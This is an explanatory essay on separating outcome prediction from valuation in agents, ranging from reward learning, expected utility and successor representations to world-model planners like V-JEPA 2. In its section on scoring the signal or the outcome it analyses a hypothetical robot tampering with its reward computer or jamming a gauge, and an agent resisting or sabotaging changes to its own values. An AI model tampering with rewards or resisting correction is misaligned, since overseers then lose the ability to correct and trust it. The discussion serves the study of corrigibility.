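# Separating outcome prediction from value learning, and representing several dimensions of value

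## Predicting outcomes and valuing them

An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as an animal, a person, a company or a computer program. It can compare its options by keeping a single number for each one, learned from how well that option has turned out before. Or it can predict the outcome of each option and then rate the predicted outcomes. This second method needs an outcome predictor, which learns what follows from an action, and an evaluator, which rates how good a predicted outcome is. "Outcome" here means what an action brings about, described without judging whether it is good.

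Economists and philosophers have separated predicting outcomes from valuing them for about a century, using the terms probability and utility. Machine-learning researchers adopted the separation later. Its main advantage is that when what an agent wants changes but the world does not, the agent can keep its predictions and revise only its values.

### Rewards, policies and value functions

Most of the machine-learning vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a loop in which the agent takes an action at each time step and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The state is whatever information the agent has about its situation, and the reward is a single number. A policy is the rule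 the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. In a task with no natural end that total can be infinite, so researchers usually discount it: for every further step of delay they multiply a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The discounted total, called the return, is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 arriving on the third step counts for 0.81. For each state, a policy's value function gives the agent's average return if it starts there and follows that policy.

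*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses chess to distinguish rewards from values, which are easy to confuse. A player who cares only about winning assigns a reward of 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to everything else. Losing the queen therefore gives a reward of 0, but it lowers the value of the position because a player without a queen will probably lose. A value thus combines a forecast of outcomes with a judgment of how good they are.

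Van Roy also shows what can go wrong when a designer rewards a state for the outcome it is expected to lead to. An agent can wait in a common state, where the reward is 0, or pass through a stepping stone, where the reward is −1, to reach a goal with a large reward M. From the goal it drops back to the common state, where it is usually stuck for a long time. The best policy is to keep moving towards the goal. Suppose the designer gives the stepping stone a reward of M/20 because it leads somewhere good. If M is large and visits to the goal are rare enough, the best policy under the new reward is to stay on the stepping stone forever. That policy earns −1 at every step under the true reward, which is the worst possible average.

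### Learning a value from prediction errors

An agent rarely starts out with the right values, so it has to estimate them. The usual method rests on a simple consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the reward expected on the next step plus γ times the value of the state expected to follow. If an agent's estimates break this condition, at least one of them is wrong. Temporal-difference learning turns the discrepancy into a correction. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, the agent updates its stored value V(s) like this:

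V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. The step size α sets how far the agent moves its estimate towards the new one.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the rule with a drive home, where the "reward" is minutes elapsed and there is no discounting. The driver leaves the office expecting the journey to take 30 minutes. Five minutes later, the driver reaches the car, sees that it is raining, and expects another 35 minutes. The prediction error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10 minutes. With α at one half, the estimate for "leaving the office" immediately rises from 30 to 35 minutes. A learner that waited for the actual result could not have corrected the estimate until the driver got home, 43 minutes after leaving the office.

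Another of their examples concerns what a stored value leaves out. A learner sees eight short episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B with no reward, and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. The value of B is clearly 6/8, or 3/4. The value of A could defensibly be 0, the only return that followed it, or 3/4, because A led to B. Temporal-difference learning, run over the same data until it settles, gives 3/4, the same value an agent would get by fitting a model of the transitions and calculating the value from that model.

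The learner therefore arrives at the values a model would give without having the model, which saves memory and computation. With n states, a table of values takes memory proportional to n, while Sutton and Barto estimate that the model takes around n² memory and that the conventional calculation of values from it takes around n³ steps. But when its rewards change, the learner has no model from which to recalculate the values.

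### A delivery robot whose values change

For example, a robot that carries parcels around a building might make 9 deliveries and damage 5 items per shift under its usual policy, P. Deliveries and damaged items are attributes, or measurable dimensions of the outcome. The robot's owner gives each attribute a weight that sets how much it counts, with 1 for a delivery and −1 for a damaged item. Without discounting, the value of P is the weighted sum, 9 − 5 = 4.

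Then the owner decides that damage should count double, so the weights become (1, −2) and P is worth 9 − 10 = −1. Staying parked is now better because it delivers nothing, breaks nothing and is worth 0 under either set of weights. This is a case of revaluation, in which the value of an outcome changes but the way the world produces it stays the same.

A robot that stored only the number 4 cannot calculate the correction. The 4 could have come from 4 deliveries and no damage, in which case the new value would still be 4, or from 104 deliveries and 100 breakages, in which case it would be −96. The robot has to learn the new value by collecting rewards under the new weights. If it treats each shift as one step, with α = 0.1, and every shift goes exactly as before, the stored value falls from 4 to 3.5, then to 3.05. It drops below zero only after the sixteenth shift, by which time the robot has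 broken another 80 items.

A robot that stored the pair (9, 5), and the weights separately, does one line of arithmetic and stays parked.

The robot can learn the pair with ordinary temporal-difference updates, which Sutton and Barto note also work for signals other than reward. It runs the update once on its count of deliveries and once on its count of breakages. Successor features are a general version of this idea. However, the pair describes only policy P. If someone waxes the floors and P starts to break eight items a shift, both robots have to relearn. The pair also doesn't help if the owner begins to mind noise, which neither robot counted.

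### Expected utility

Decision theorists had written the same division into a formula long before anyone built such a robot. For an act A,

EU(A) = Σ P(o; A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome o, P(o; A) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does A, and U(o) is its utility, a number for how good it is. The expected-utility article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through a small case. Someone going for a walk thinks that rain has a probability of 0.6. Taking an umbrella means staying dry but encumbered, with utility 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it means getting wet, with utility 0, or walking dry and free, with utility 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5, leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take it.

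If the utilities change to 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free, and the forecast stays the same, taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice is now to leave it. The walker has changed only the second factor in each term, just as the robot's owner changed only the weights. Both sets of utilities rank the three outcomes in the same order, so an evaluator needs to store how far apart the outcomes are in value, because a ranking alone would not capture the change.

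In the statistician Leonard Savage's account, an agent finds the probability that an act will lead to an outcome by adding up the probabilities of all the states of the world in which it would do so. This requires beliefs about which state the world is in and knowledge of what the act would do in each state, neither of which involves liking or disliking anything.

The formula requires the probability of each complete outcome, but the robot stored only a pair of averages, (9, 5). Averages are enough for the robot because its combining rule, the function that turns several attributes into one number, is a weighted sum. Multi-attribute utility theory deals with combining rules for which averages are not enough.

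### How theorists came to measure belief and preference apart

We cannot directly observe the probabilities and utilities a person assigns to outcomes, and a single choice reflects both. Someone who refuses a bet may think it unlikely to win, or may not much want the prize. In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to separate the two. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* reconstructs his method, which starts with a proposition p that the person thinks is as likely true as false. The proposition must also be "ethically neutral", meaning that the person does not care in itself whether it is true. Choices are enough to find such a proposition. If someone prefers cake to bread but is indifferent between "cake if p, bread if not" and "bread if p, cake if not", then they think p is as likely true as false.

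With p in hand, Ramsey could measure utilities. Suppose the person is indifferent between "outcome 1 if p, outcome 4 otherwise" and "outcome 2 if p, outcome 3 otherwise". The probabilities are all one half, so they cancel, and what remains, as MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, derive it, is

U(1) − U(2) = U(3) − U(4)

Enough equalities of this kind give a scale of value, from which degrees of belief can then be derived. If cake is worth 10 on that scale and bread 0, and the person is indifferent between "cake if it rains, bread if not" and a sure thing worth 6, then that person's degree of belief in rain is 0.6.

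In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived utilities from preferences among lotteries. In 1954 Savage derived both from preferences. One of his axioms is the sure-thing principle, by which the choice between two acts that have the same result whenever some event fails to happen should depend only on their results when it does happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) reports that preferences satisfying axioms like Savage's fit exactly one probability function and one utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit on the utility scale. How far real choices reveal these two functions is disputed.

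Ramsey and Savage both inferred beliefs and values from choices. Decision analysis, which formalises important decisions, asks about each directly. Ronald Howard, who named the field, also devised policy iteration, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, in 1960. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint a 1980 paper in which Howard imagines offering someone x dollars to take a pill that kills with probability p. To find the payment that would make the person indifferent, Howard first asks how they would trade yearly consumption against length of life, and then how they feel about risk. He then adds a probability distribution over consumption and remaining years, and calculates x.

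For risks that one party imposes on another, the same paper proposes that evidence about preferences must come from the person at risk, while experts assess the size of the risk. Howard's later textbook, *Foundations of Decision Analysis* (Pearson), keeps the division between prediction and valuation, with one part headed "Characterizing What You Know" and another "Characterizing What You Want".

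### Separate prediction and several dimensions of value

The robot that stores (9, 5) separates predicting outcomes from valuing them, and it represents more than one dimension of value. An agent can have either of these features without the other.

Sutton and Barto's hypothetical maze shows how separating outcome prediction from value learning helps even when reward is the only dimension of value. A rat turns left or right at a first junction and again at a second, and ends in one of four boxes. After a first left the boxes hold rewards of 0 and 4, and after a first right they hold 2 and 3. One kind of rat stores a value for each turn. Another stores a map of which turns lead to which box, and a separate list of the boxes' values, one number per box. Suppose each rat is then placed directly in the best box and finds a reward of 1 instead of 4. The rat with the map can work out that it should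 now turn right twice, for a reward of 3. The rat with stored turn values has to run the maze again, perhaps many times, before its first choice changes.

In the opposite case, a delivery robot might receive two ratings after each job, one from the customer and one from the building manager. It would learn the expected total of each by temporal-difference learning, and so store two numbers for every policy. Animals may do something similar. Their appetitive and aversive systems, which handle attraction and avoidance, have different properties and use different brain mechanisms. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that a single reward number fits poorly with this difference, but they don't develop the idea.

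The rated robot has two dimensions of value, so it can adjust at once if its owner decides to give the manager's ratings more weight and the customer's less. But each rating is a person's judgment of the outcomes, and the robot stores no forecast of the outcomes themselves, such as late parcels, scratched doors or noise in the corridor. If the customer stops minding lateness and starts minding noise, the customer's score is as out of date as the stored 4 was, and the robot has to collect new ratings, job by job, to correct it.

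## World models with a separate evaluator

The robot that stored (9, 5) had a forecast for only one policy. An agent can also learn a world model, an outcome predictor that forecasts the next state from the current state and a possible action. The agent can feed each forecast back in as the next starting state to predict where a sequence of actions leads, even one it has never tried. It then needs an evaluator to rate the final states.

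### One decision, step by step

Suppose the delivery robot is in the lobby with a parcel for the third floor, and its owner gives a delivery a weight of 1 and a damaged item a weight of −2. The robot proposes taking the stairs. Its world model forecasts that the parcel is certain to arrive but has a 30% chance of being damaged, which the evaluator scores as 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. The robot accepts only plans that score above 0.5, so it rejects the stairs and proposes the lift. The world model forecasts that the parcel is also certain to arrive by lift, with a 5% chance of damage. The evaluator scores this plan at 0.9, and the robot sets off.

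The lift jolts and dents the parcel. This event trains the world model, which should now put the risk of damage in the lift above 5%. The robot can learn this without being told whether dents are bad. The evaluator learns from a different signal, either a reward or a person's judgment. If the owner doesn't mind the dent, the weight on damage should shrink while the predicted risk of dents stays the same. A robot with one stored value for "take the lift" would have to adjust that single number for both the higher risk and the owner's indifference.

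The robot can also learn which plans to propose first, based on how well its earlier proposals turned out. This saves time but can undo some of the benefit of predicting outcomes.

### A network that proposes, predicts and decides

In *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making* (2021), Herd, Krueger and colleagues built this loop as a neural network to model how people make slow, difficult choices. A proposer suggests one plan to suit the situation and the current goal. A predictor forecasts the state the plan will lead to, then what that state provides and whether it meets the goal. An actor, modelled on the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help to select actions), accepts or rejects the plan based only on its predicted value. If the actor rejects the plan, the proposer tries another, up to a limit of five. Once the actor accepts a plan, a critic compares the reward that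 follows with the reward it predicted.

The critic's prediction error trains the actor and the proposer. When the actor accepts a plan, the predictor learns from the true state, the true outcome and the outcome's true value. The evaluator is therefore split between the value forecast at the end of the predictor and the actor's decision to accept or reject a plan.

The network has only 975 simulated neurons, including 100 in the proposer and 100 in each of the predictor's two layers. Its task has ten situations, five plans and four goals, such as food, water or shelter. In each situation, each plan leads to a fixed state, and each state provides one outcome. The network earns a reward if that outcome matches a randomly drawn goal. There are 200 combinations of situation, plan and goal (10 × 5 × 4), though the paper gives 240.

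In each run, Herd and colleagues withheld four of the 40 pairings of a situation with a goal from training and used them as a test. The network had encountered each withheld pairing's situation and goal during training, but never together, so the test is a small case of revaluation. The table gives the percentage of good choices, averaged over 50 runs. Choosing at random succeeds about 32% of the time.

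| Version of the network | Trained pairings | Withheld pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 95.9% | 47.7% |
| Plans proposed at random | 95.8% | 92.0% |
| Predicts only value | 92.9% | 25.9% |
| Makes no prediction | 69.9% | 21.1% |
| Predicts in one unstructured step | 89.0% | 20.6% |

The full network does surprisingly badly on the withheld pairings because the actor often accepts the proposer's first plan out of habit. By the end of training, the first plan was right 74.2% of the time, so the actor had learned to accept it. On withheld pairings, the first plan was right only 22.4% of the time. When Herd and colleagues replaced the learned proposer with random proposals, the actor had to rely on the forecasts, and the score rose to 92.0%. The network was slower, though, because it had to consider more plans per decision.

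The version that predicts only value reduces the situation, the plan and the goal to one number. With some extra training on random plans, it nearly matches the full network on pairings it has seen (without that training, its score falls to 86.9%). It does no better than chance on the withheld pairings. The version with no prediction was worse still. It scored 33.1% on the trained pairings with its original settings, about the same as guessing. It reached 69.9% only after the researchers raised the threshold for accepting a plan and added a penalty for failure, which the other versions in the table did not have.

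The unstructured version in the last row predicts the same state, outcome and value as the full network, and its layers are four times as large, but it fails the test. So predicting outcomes isn't enough to pass. Keeping the goal out of the forecast seems to be what helped. The full network forecasts the next state from the situation and the plan, and uses the goal only afterwards. In the unstructured version, the goal enters at the first layer with everything else, so the network can learn a separate answer for every combination of inputs.

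The value-only and unstructured versions should be compared with the full network's 47.7%, because they also had a learned proposer. The paper has no version that predicts only value and proposes at random, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be without a learned proposer. The researchers also built the two prediction steps by hand to match the task, and they leave open how a brain or a program would find such steps itself.

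In a riskier version of the task, where one outcome sometimes brought a large punishment, the researchers changed one part of the network at a time. Strengthening the actor's pathway for "no" made the network accept fewer bad plans. In another experiment, they trained the actor on an even mix of good and bad plans but trained the predictor mostly on one or the other, like a person who hears mainly about other people's successes or accidents. The network chose badly 7.9% of the time when the predictor had trained mostly on bad plans, and 46.6% of the time when it had trained mostly on good ones. Someone who saw only the choices could easily have mistaken this effect of the predictor's training for a taste for risk.

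### LeCun's design

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a similar but much more ambitious machine in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the current state, and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores how bad each one is. The actor revises the sequence to minimize the total cost. The machine then carries out the first action, stores the states and costs in memory, and starts again from the new state it perceives. Engineers call this cycle model-predictive control and were using it long before machine learning researchers adopted it.

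The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The ICᵢ are intrinsic costs, which the designer fixes in advance. For a robot they might cover physical damage, low energy reserves or the pain of nearby humans. LeCun wants them to stay immutable, so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour by learning. The TCⱼ make up the critic, which learns to forecast later intrinsic costs. In the simplest scheme, the agent takes an earlier state and a later one from memory and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

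[IC(later state) − TC(earlier state)]²

The critic lets the agent account for the distant future without running the world model that far ahead. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ to suit the task.

This evaluator handles several dimensions of value, since each intrinsic cost can measure a different attribute and the weights can change at any time. But it always combines the costs as a weighted sum. The critic also brings back a problem that the separation was meant to solve. If it has learned to forecast the total intrinsic cost under one set of weights, its forecasts are wrong when the configurator changes those weights, just as the robot's stored 4 was. Training a separate critic for each intrinsic cost would avoid this.

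LeCun's agent can also copy the results of its planning into a fast policy that acts without predicting anything. This policy is useful for driving a familiar road, but it could become outdated in the same way as the proposer in Herd and colleagues' network.

Much of the design was only a sketch. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists exactly how to train the critic and how to build the configurator among the things still to define. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a commentary on the proposal, adds that people could change the agent's motives only through the configurator, and that LeCun mentions cost terms for safety without specifying them.

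### What researchers have built of it

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at a startup called AMI. Researchers have made more progress on the world model than on any other part of the design.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues (2025) trained a world model at Meta using a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a predictor forecasts the next embedding instead of the next image. The researchers first trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. These included both successes and failures, with no rewards and no labels to distinguish them.

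A person gives the arm a task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The planner tries hundreds of action sequences in the world model and scores each by the distance between the forecast embedding and the embedding of the picture. It repeats this several times, sampling closer to the best sequences, then carries out one action and plans again. Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, running ten trials of each task in each laboratory. It picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded behaviour, succeeded in 15% and 10%. The planner also needed two pictures of intermediate steps for these tasks.

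The researchers also ran the same kind of planner on Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed the pick-and-place task.

V-JEPA 2 has the world model and planner from LeCun's architecture, but not the intrinsic costs, critic or configurator. Its evaluator only measures the distance between a predicted state and a goal image. Revaluation is easy because a person can replace the image without changing the world model. But an image of a cup on a shelf doesn't show how much it matters to get the cup there quickly or to avoid knocking over a glass on the way.

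A plain distance also weights every part of the embedding equally, whether or not it matters for the task. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the raw cost averages squared differences over 256 image patches, each represented by 1,280 numbers. The paper trains a better cost while keeping the encoder and world model fixed, which cleanly separates learning the cost from learning to predict outcomes. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) uses the plain distance and keeps the encoder and predictor fixed during planning.

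Other work separates the world model from the evaluator less cleanly. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder so that the distance between two embeddings reflects how many steps it takes to get from one state to the other, which makes the distance a learned value function for reaching a goal. They then trained the predictor on top of this encoder. In a simulated maze, their best version reached the goal in 63% of trials, against 54% for the better of two standard versions trained on prediction. In a room divided by a wall with a door, it succeeded in 71% of trials against 55% when the agent took small steps, and in 96% against 89% when it took larger ones. When they trained the same encoder on value and prediction together, success fell to 43% in the maze, and to 61% with small steps and 85% with larger steps in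 the divided room.

*Traj-LeWM* (2026) also trains the encoder with a learned cost, which it applies to the whole predicted path in addition to measuring the distance at the end. These encoders are better suited to reaching places, but their training already favors the information that matters for that goal. If the owner started to care about something else, the encoder might have discarded the relevant information. The encoder would then have to be retrained, and the predictor would have to learn again from the new embeddings.

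### Scoring the signal or scoring the outcome

The designer of an agent with a world model can have the evaluator score the reward signal the agent expects to receive, or score the predicted outcome using the agent's current values. The two scores usually agree, but they differ when the agent can affect the reward signal.

Suppose the delivery robot gets its reward from an office computer that logs deliveries and damage. With the original weights, a normal shift earns it a reward of 4. The robot's world model is good enough to include the computer. One plan the robot considers is to spend the shift breaking into the computer and setting the reward to 1,000.

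If the evaluator scores the expected signal, the tampering plan gets 1,000 and the usual policy gets 4, so the robot chooses tampering. This happens even though the forecast is correct and the planner is working correctly. A better world model would only make the robot more likely to find such a plan. If the evaluator instead scores the predicted outcome by the robot's present weights, the tampering plan scores 0 because it delivers nothing and damages nothing, and the robot chooses the usual policy.

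*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay on agents that plan with learned models, argues that such an agent is generally not trying to maximise its reward signal, even though it was trained with reward. Its goals depend on which parts of its world model the training has marked as desirable. After an unexpected reward, a simple learning rule gives credit to whatever the agent was considering at the time, which might be food, friendship, or sometimes the reward signal itself. The essay therefore argues that an agent may come to want a higher reward, all else being equal, while still caring about other things.

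Whichever concept predicts a reward first also has an advantage. A child learns that candy predicts a certain pleasure, and later learns that some brain signals predict it too. By then the candy already predicts the reward, so no prediction error remains to make the brain signals attractive in themselves.

A drawback of judging outcomes by present values is that an agent may resist changes to those values. Suppose the robot foresees that its owner will double the weight on damage, and that it will then stay parked. By its present weights, staying parked is worse than a normal shift, so the robot has a reason to prevent the change. The essay says that any agent that understands how its desires get edited would by default sabotage the process, unless it had come to value being corrected. Researchers call an agent that accepts correction corrigible. Separating forecasts from values lets an owner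 revise the values without changing the forecasts, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to allow the revision.

LeCun's intrinsic costs score predicted states, so they evaluate outcomes. But some of them would rely on instruments, such as a gauge for the energy reserve. If the state includes the gauge reading, a plan to jam the gauge at "full" scores as well as a plan to recharge. Making the cost function immutable protects its formula but doesn't prevent tampering with the gauge.

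### Models that predict only value

Some of the best planning programs do not predict outcomes in the ordinary sense. DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go with a learned model trained to forecast the reward, the value and the move its search would choose, but not the board. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains why forecasting both reward and value helps. If the value drops suddenly along an imagined sequence of actions, the reward forecast shows whether the agent has just collected a reward or its value estimates contradict each other.

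The theory behind such models is value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment, for a given policy π and value function v, if it gives the same answer for

(expected next reward under π) + γ × (expected v of the next state)

The model can get everything else wrong. It can leave out the colour of the walls, and it can treat two states as one if they have the same value. For an agent with limited capacity, this is an advantage over forecasting every detail.

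A value-equivalent model can fail when values change, as happened with the robot that stored only the number 4. Suppose one route around the building gives 9 deliveries and 5 damaged items, and another gives 4 deliveries and no damage. The routes are worth the same under the original weights, so the model can merge them. If it does, it cannot distinguish them once damage counts double. The value-only network of Herd and colleagues had similar difficulty with new pairings of situation and goal. They add that a large network trained only on value might still form internal forecasts of outcomes, given millions of examples.

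The objection holds in chess, where the goal never changes. For an agent whose values may change, the designer can require a model that is value-equivalent for several value functions at once. A model that must predict deliveries and damage separately has to distinguish the two routes, but it can still ignore the colour of the walls. Successor features involve a similar compromise.

### Planners that exploit errors in the model

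A planner searches for the plan with the best predicted score, but a plan can score well either because it is good or because the world model is wrong about it. The more plans the planner compares, the more these errors tend to inflate the winning score. If all the plans are equally good and the errors in their scores are random, independent and normally distributed, the winner's score will on average be too high by about 0.6 standard deviations with two plans and about 3.2 with 800, the number V-JEPA 2 samples in each round of its search.

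Real errors are usually worse than random ones, because they cluster where the agent has little data. Assran and colleagues limited each action of the robot arm to about 13 centimetres because larger movements were rare in the training data. The forecasts were imperfect even within that limit. In one test, the planner's score was best for a movement of about 0.05, when the correct movement was 0.1. Errors also build up as the model uses its own forecasts as inputs, so long plans are less reliable than short ones.

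The evaluator can also mislead the search. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) reports that the distance to a goal image may not shrink steadily as a plan improves, so a planner can get stuck on a mediocre plan that scores better than similar plans. Its method trains the model to give higher costs to plans that stray further from a path known to reach the goal.

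One reply is that the agent discovers its prediction errors when it acts. V-JEPA 2 carries out only the first action of each plan and then observes again. In the network of Herd and colleagues, the predictor learned only about plans that the actor accepted, and its forecasts for neglected plans slowly became wrong. Eventually it forecast a good outcome for a bad plan, the actor chose that plan, and the poor result corrected the forecast. Learning this way is tolerable when a mistake means one missed reward, but not when an action could destroy the robot.

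Agents without a world model have a similar problem. Many of them choose the action with the highest stored value, and those values also contain errors. An agent with a separate predictor can at least compare its forecast with what happened, without waiting for a reward.

### Values in the choice of possibilities

The most philosophical objection is that the predictor was never free of values. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz) gives the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether people mix meat and dairy, but still asks "should I have meat or dairy?" when planning lunch, where someone else might ask whether to have something spicy. The question affects what Masha eats.

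In reinforcement learning, an agent's state space is the way it divides the world into states and actions. Aronowitz argues that in humans this division is part of what a person values, but accepts that for some agents it merely reflects values located elsewhere. For example, the designer of a robot that escapes from hedge mazes can fix the reward first, then pick the state space that best balances the quality of the robot's plans against the computation they require. The reward and the circumstances then explain the whole division.

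People don't get their divisions this way. Aronowitz cites an experiment in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which matches how French uses verbs of motion. Other divisions come from architecture, from surprise or, as with Masha, from values a person has given up. Aronowitz concludes that the divisions make a contribution of their own, since current rewards don't explain them.

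This changes the advice one would give. Hamza, another of Aronowitz's characters, cares about birds but, when buying windows, classifies them as single-pane or double-pane, although the coating on the glass matters far more to birds. The usual view is that Hamza has the right values but describes the options poorly. Aronowitz instead considers Hamza ambivalent about birds, and thinks Hamza could become consistent by changing either the description or the values.

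Aronowitz applies the argument only to agents with limited computing power. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an act has the same value however finely one divides the possibilities, so the division would make no difference to an ideal agent. The argument also does not apply to artificial agents like the maze robot, whose designers derive the state space from the reward.

V-JEPA 2 doesn't fit that exception very well. Its encoder learned its distinctions from video before anyone gave it a goal, and Assran and colleagues filtered part of that video to resemble existing collections of cooking and other everyday activities. The training method also favours predictable features. Assran and colleagues give the exact position of each blade of grass as an example of a detail it can leave out. Calling these distinctions values may be a stretch, but an evaluator can only weigh differences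 that the predictor represents. An owner who turned out to care about the grass would therefore have to retrain the world model as well as change the evaluator's weights.

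## Predicting future outcomes as a vector

A planner with a world model has to simulate many possible futures for each decision, which is why V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose an action. An agent can skip most of this work by learning the long-run total of each attribute directly, as the delivery robot did when it learned that policy P leads to 9 deliveries and 5 damaged items a shift. These totals form a vector, and the evaluator only has to multiply each total by its weight and add the results. But each vector describes one policy, so when the agent's values change, its options depend on which policies it has already learned about.

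### The successor representation

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing each state by the states that tend to follow it. For a fixed policy, this successor representation stores M(s, j), the expected number of visits to state j by an agent that starts in s, with later visits discounted by γ. If R(j) is the reward for being in j, the value of s is

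V(s) = Σ M(s, j) × R(j)

where the sum runs over every state j.

Suppose the robot always goes from the lobby to the lift and from the lift to the third floor, where the trip ends. With γ = 0.9, the lobby's row of M is 1 for the lobby, 0.9 for the lift and 0.81 for the third floor. If the third floor has a reward of 1 and the other states have none, the lobby is worth 0.81. Tenants then complain that the robot crowds the lift, so the owner gives the lift a reward of −0.5. The lobby's value becomes 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36, and the robot can calculate this without making another trip.

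The robot learns M with the same temporal-difference rule that it would use for values, except that being in state j takes the place of the reward:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + α [1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)]

Here 1(s = j) equals 1 if the robot is in j and 0 otherwise.

Dayan was mainly concerned with how an agent should generalise from one state to another. Two offices may share a wall but open onto different corridors. A robot ends up in different places depending on which office it leaves, so the offices have different rows of M, and what the robot learns about one may not apply to the other.

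The table for a building with 1,000 locations has a million entries, and an agent that keeps several policies needs a separate table for each. *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (2026) compares agents of this kind.

### General value functions

An agent can count other things besides visits to a state. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) defines a general value function, which predicts the total of any signal the agent can measure. To specify one, a designer chooses the policy, the amount to add at each step, the condition that ends the count and any amount to add at the end. In a board game, adding 1 per move and nothing at the end gives the expected number of moves remaining. Adding nothing per move, and 1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end, gives the expected result.

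Sutton and colleagues tested the idea on the Critterbot, a comma-shaped robot with three wheels and sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetism and nearby objects. Each prediction had its own small learner, which they called a demon. One demon learned to predict how many time steps the robot would take to reach a wall. Another predicted how long the robot's wheels would take to stop, and adapted when the researchers moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held it off the ground, and then to a wood floor.

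Many demons can learn from the same experience, even when learning about different policies. In one experiment, the robot spun left and right at random for 100,000 steps while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. All eight learned nearly optimal policies. Learning one such policy by practising it took about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight in turn would have taken about 200,000 steps, twice as many. In another experiment, the robot wandered at random for 8.5 hours, and from this experience a demon learned to turn it round and drive it towards a lamp.

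Horde makes many predictions but has no evaluator. The researchers let one demon at a time control behavior and left open how an agent should weigh the predictions against one another.

### Choosing actions by predicted measurements

Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, added a simple evaluator. Their agent plays the shooting game Doom from screen images and three measurements: ammunition, health and the number of monsters it has killed. For each possible action, a network predicts how much each measurement will change over the next 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. The evaluator multiplies each prediction by a goal weight and adds up the results, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks* (2019), which extends the method, gives an example with weights of 0.5 for ammunition,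 1 for health and −1 for kills. These weights make the agent seek health twice as strongly as ammunition and avoid attacking.

The method, called Direct Future Prediction, trains the agent's network to reduce the squared error between its forecasts and the measurements it later observes, without temporal-difference learning. After 50 million steps of training, the agent averaged 33.5 kills per game in a maze full of monsters. A3C, the better of two standard reward-based methods, averaged 5.6 after the same amount of training. In a more complicated maze, the scores were 16.5 and 6.7. A version of the agent also won a 2016 Doom competition held in mazes that the entrants had not seen, beating the runner-up by more than 50%.

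Dosovitskiy and Koltun then changed the goal weights without retraining the network. Each cell in the table gives the average ammunition, health and kills at the end of a game, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Weights on ammunition, health and kills | Trained with (0.5, 0.5, 1) only | Trained with random weights from 0 to 1 | Trained with random weights from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 83, 97, 34 | 92, 97, 32 | 49, 94, 29 |
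| (0, 0, 1) | 0, −4, 12 | 4, 30, 21 | 22, 71, 25 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 29, −2, 0 | 22, 4, 0 | 89, 84, 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1, 3, 3 | 9, 78, 7 | 3, 70, 8 |

An agent trained with one set of goal weights performs badly with others, even though it predicts all three measurements. When the goal is changed to health alone, it finishes with a health of about 3, while the agents trained with random weights finish with about 70 or more. This is probably because what happens over the next 32 steps depends on the agent's actions, which depend on its goal. The network therefore takes the goal weights as an input, but it can't learn their effect if they never vary in training.

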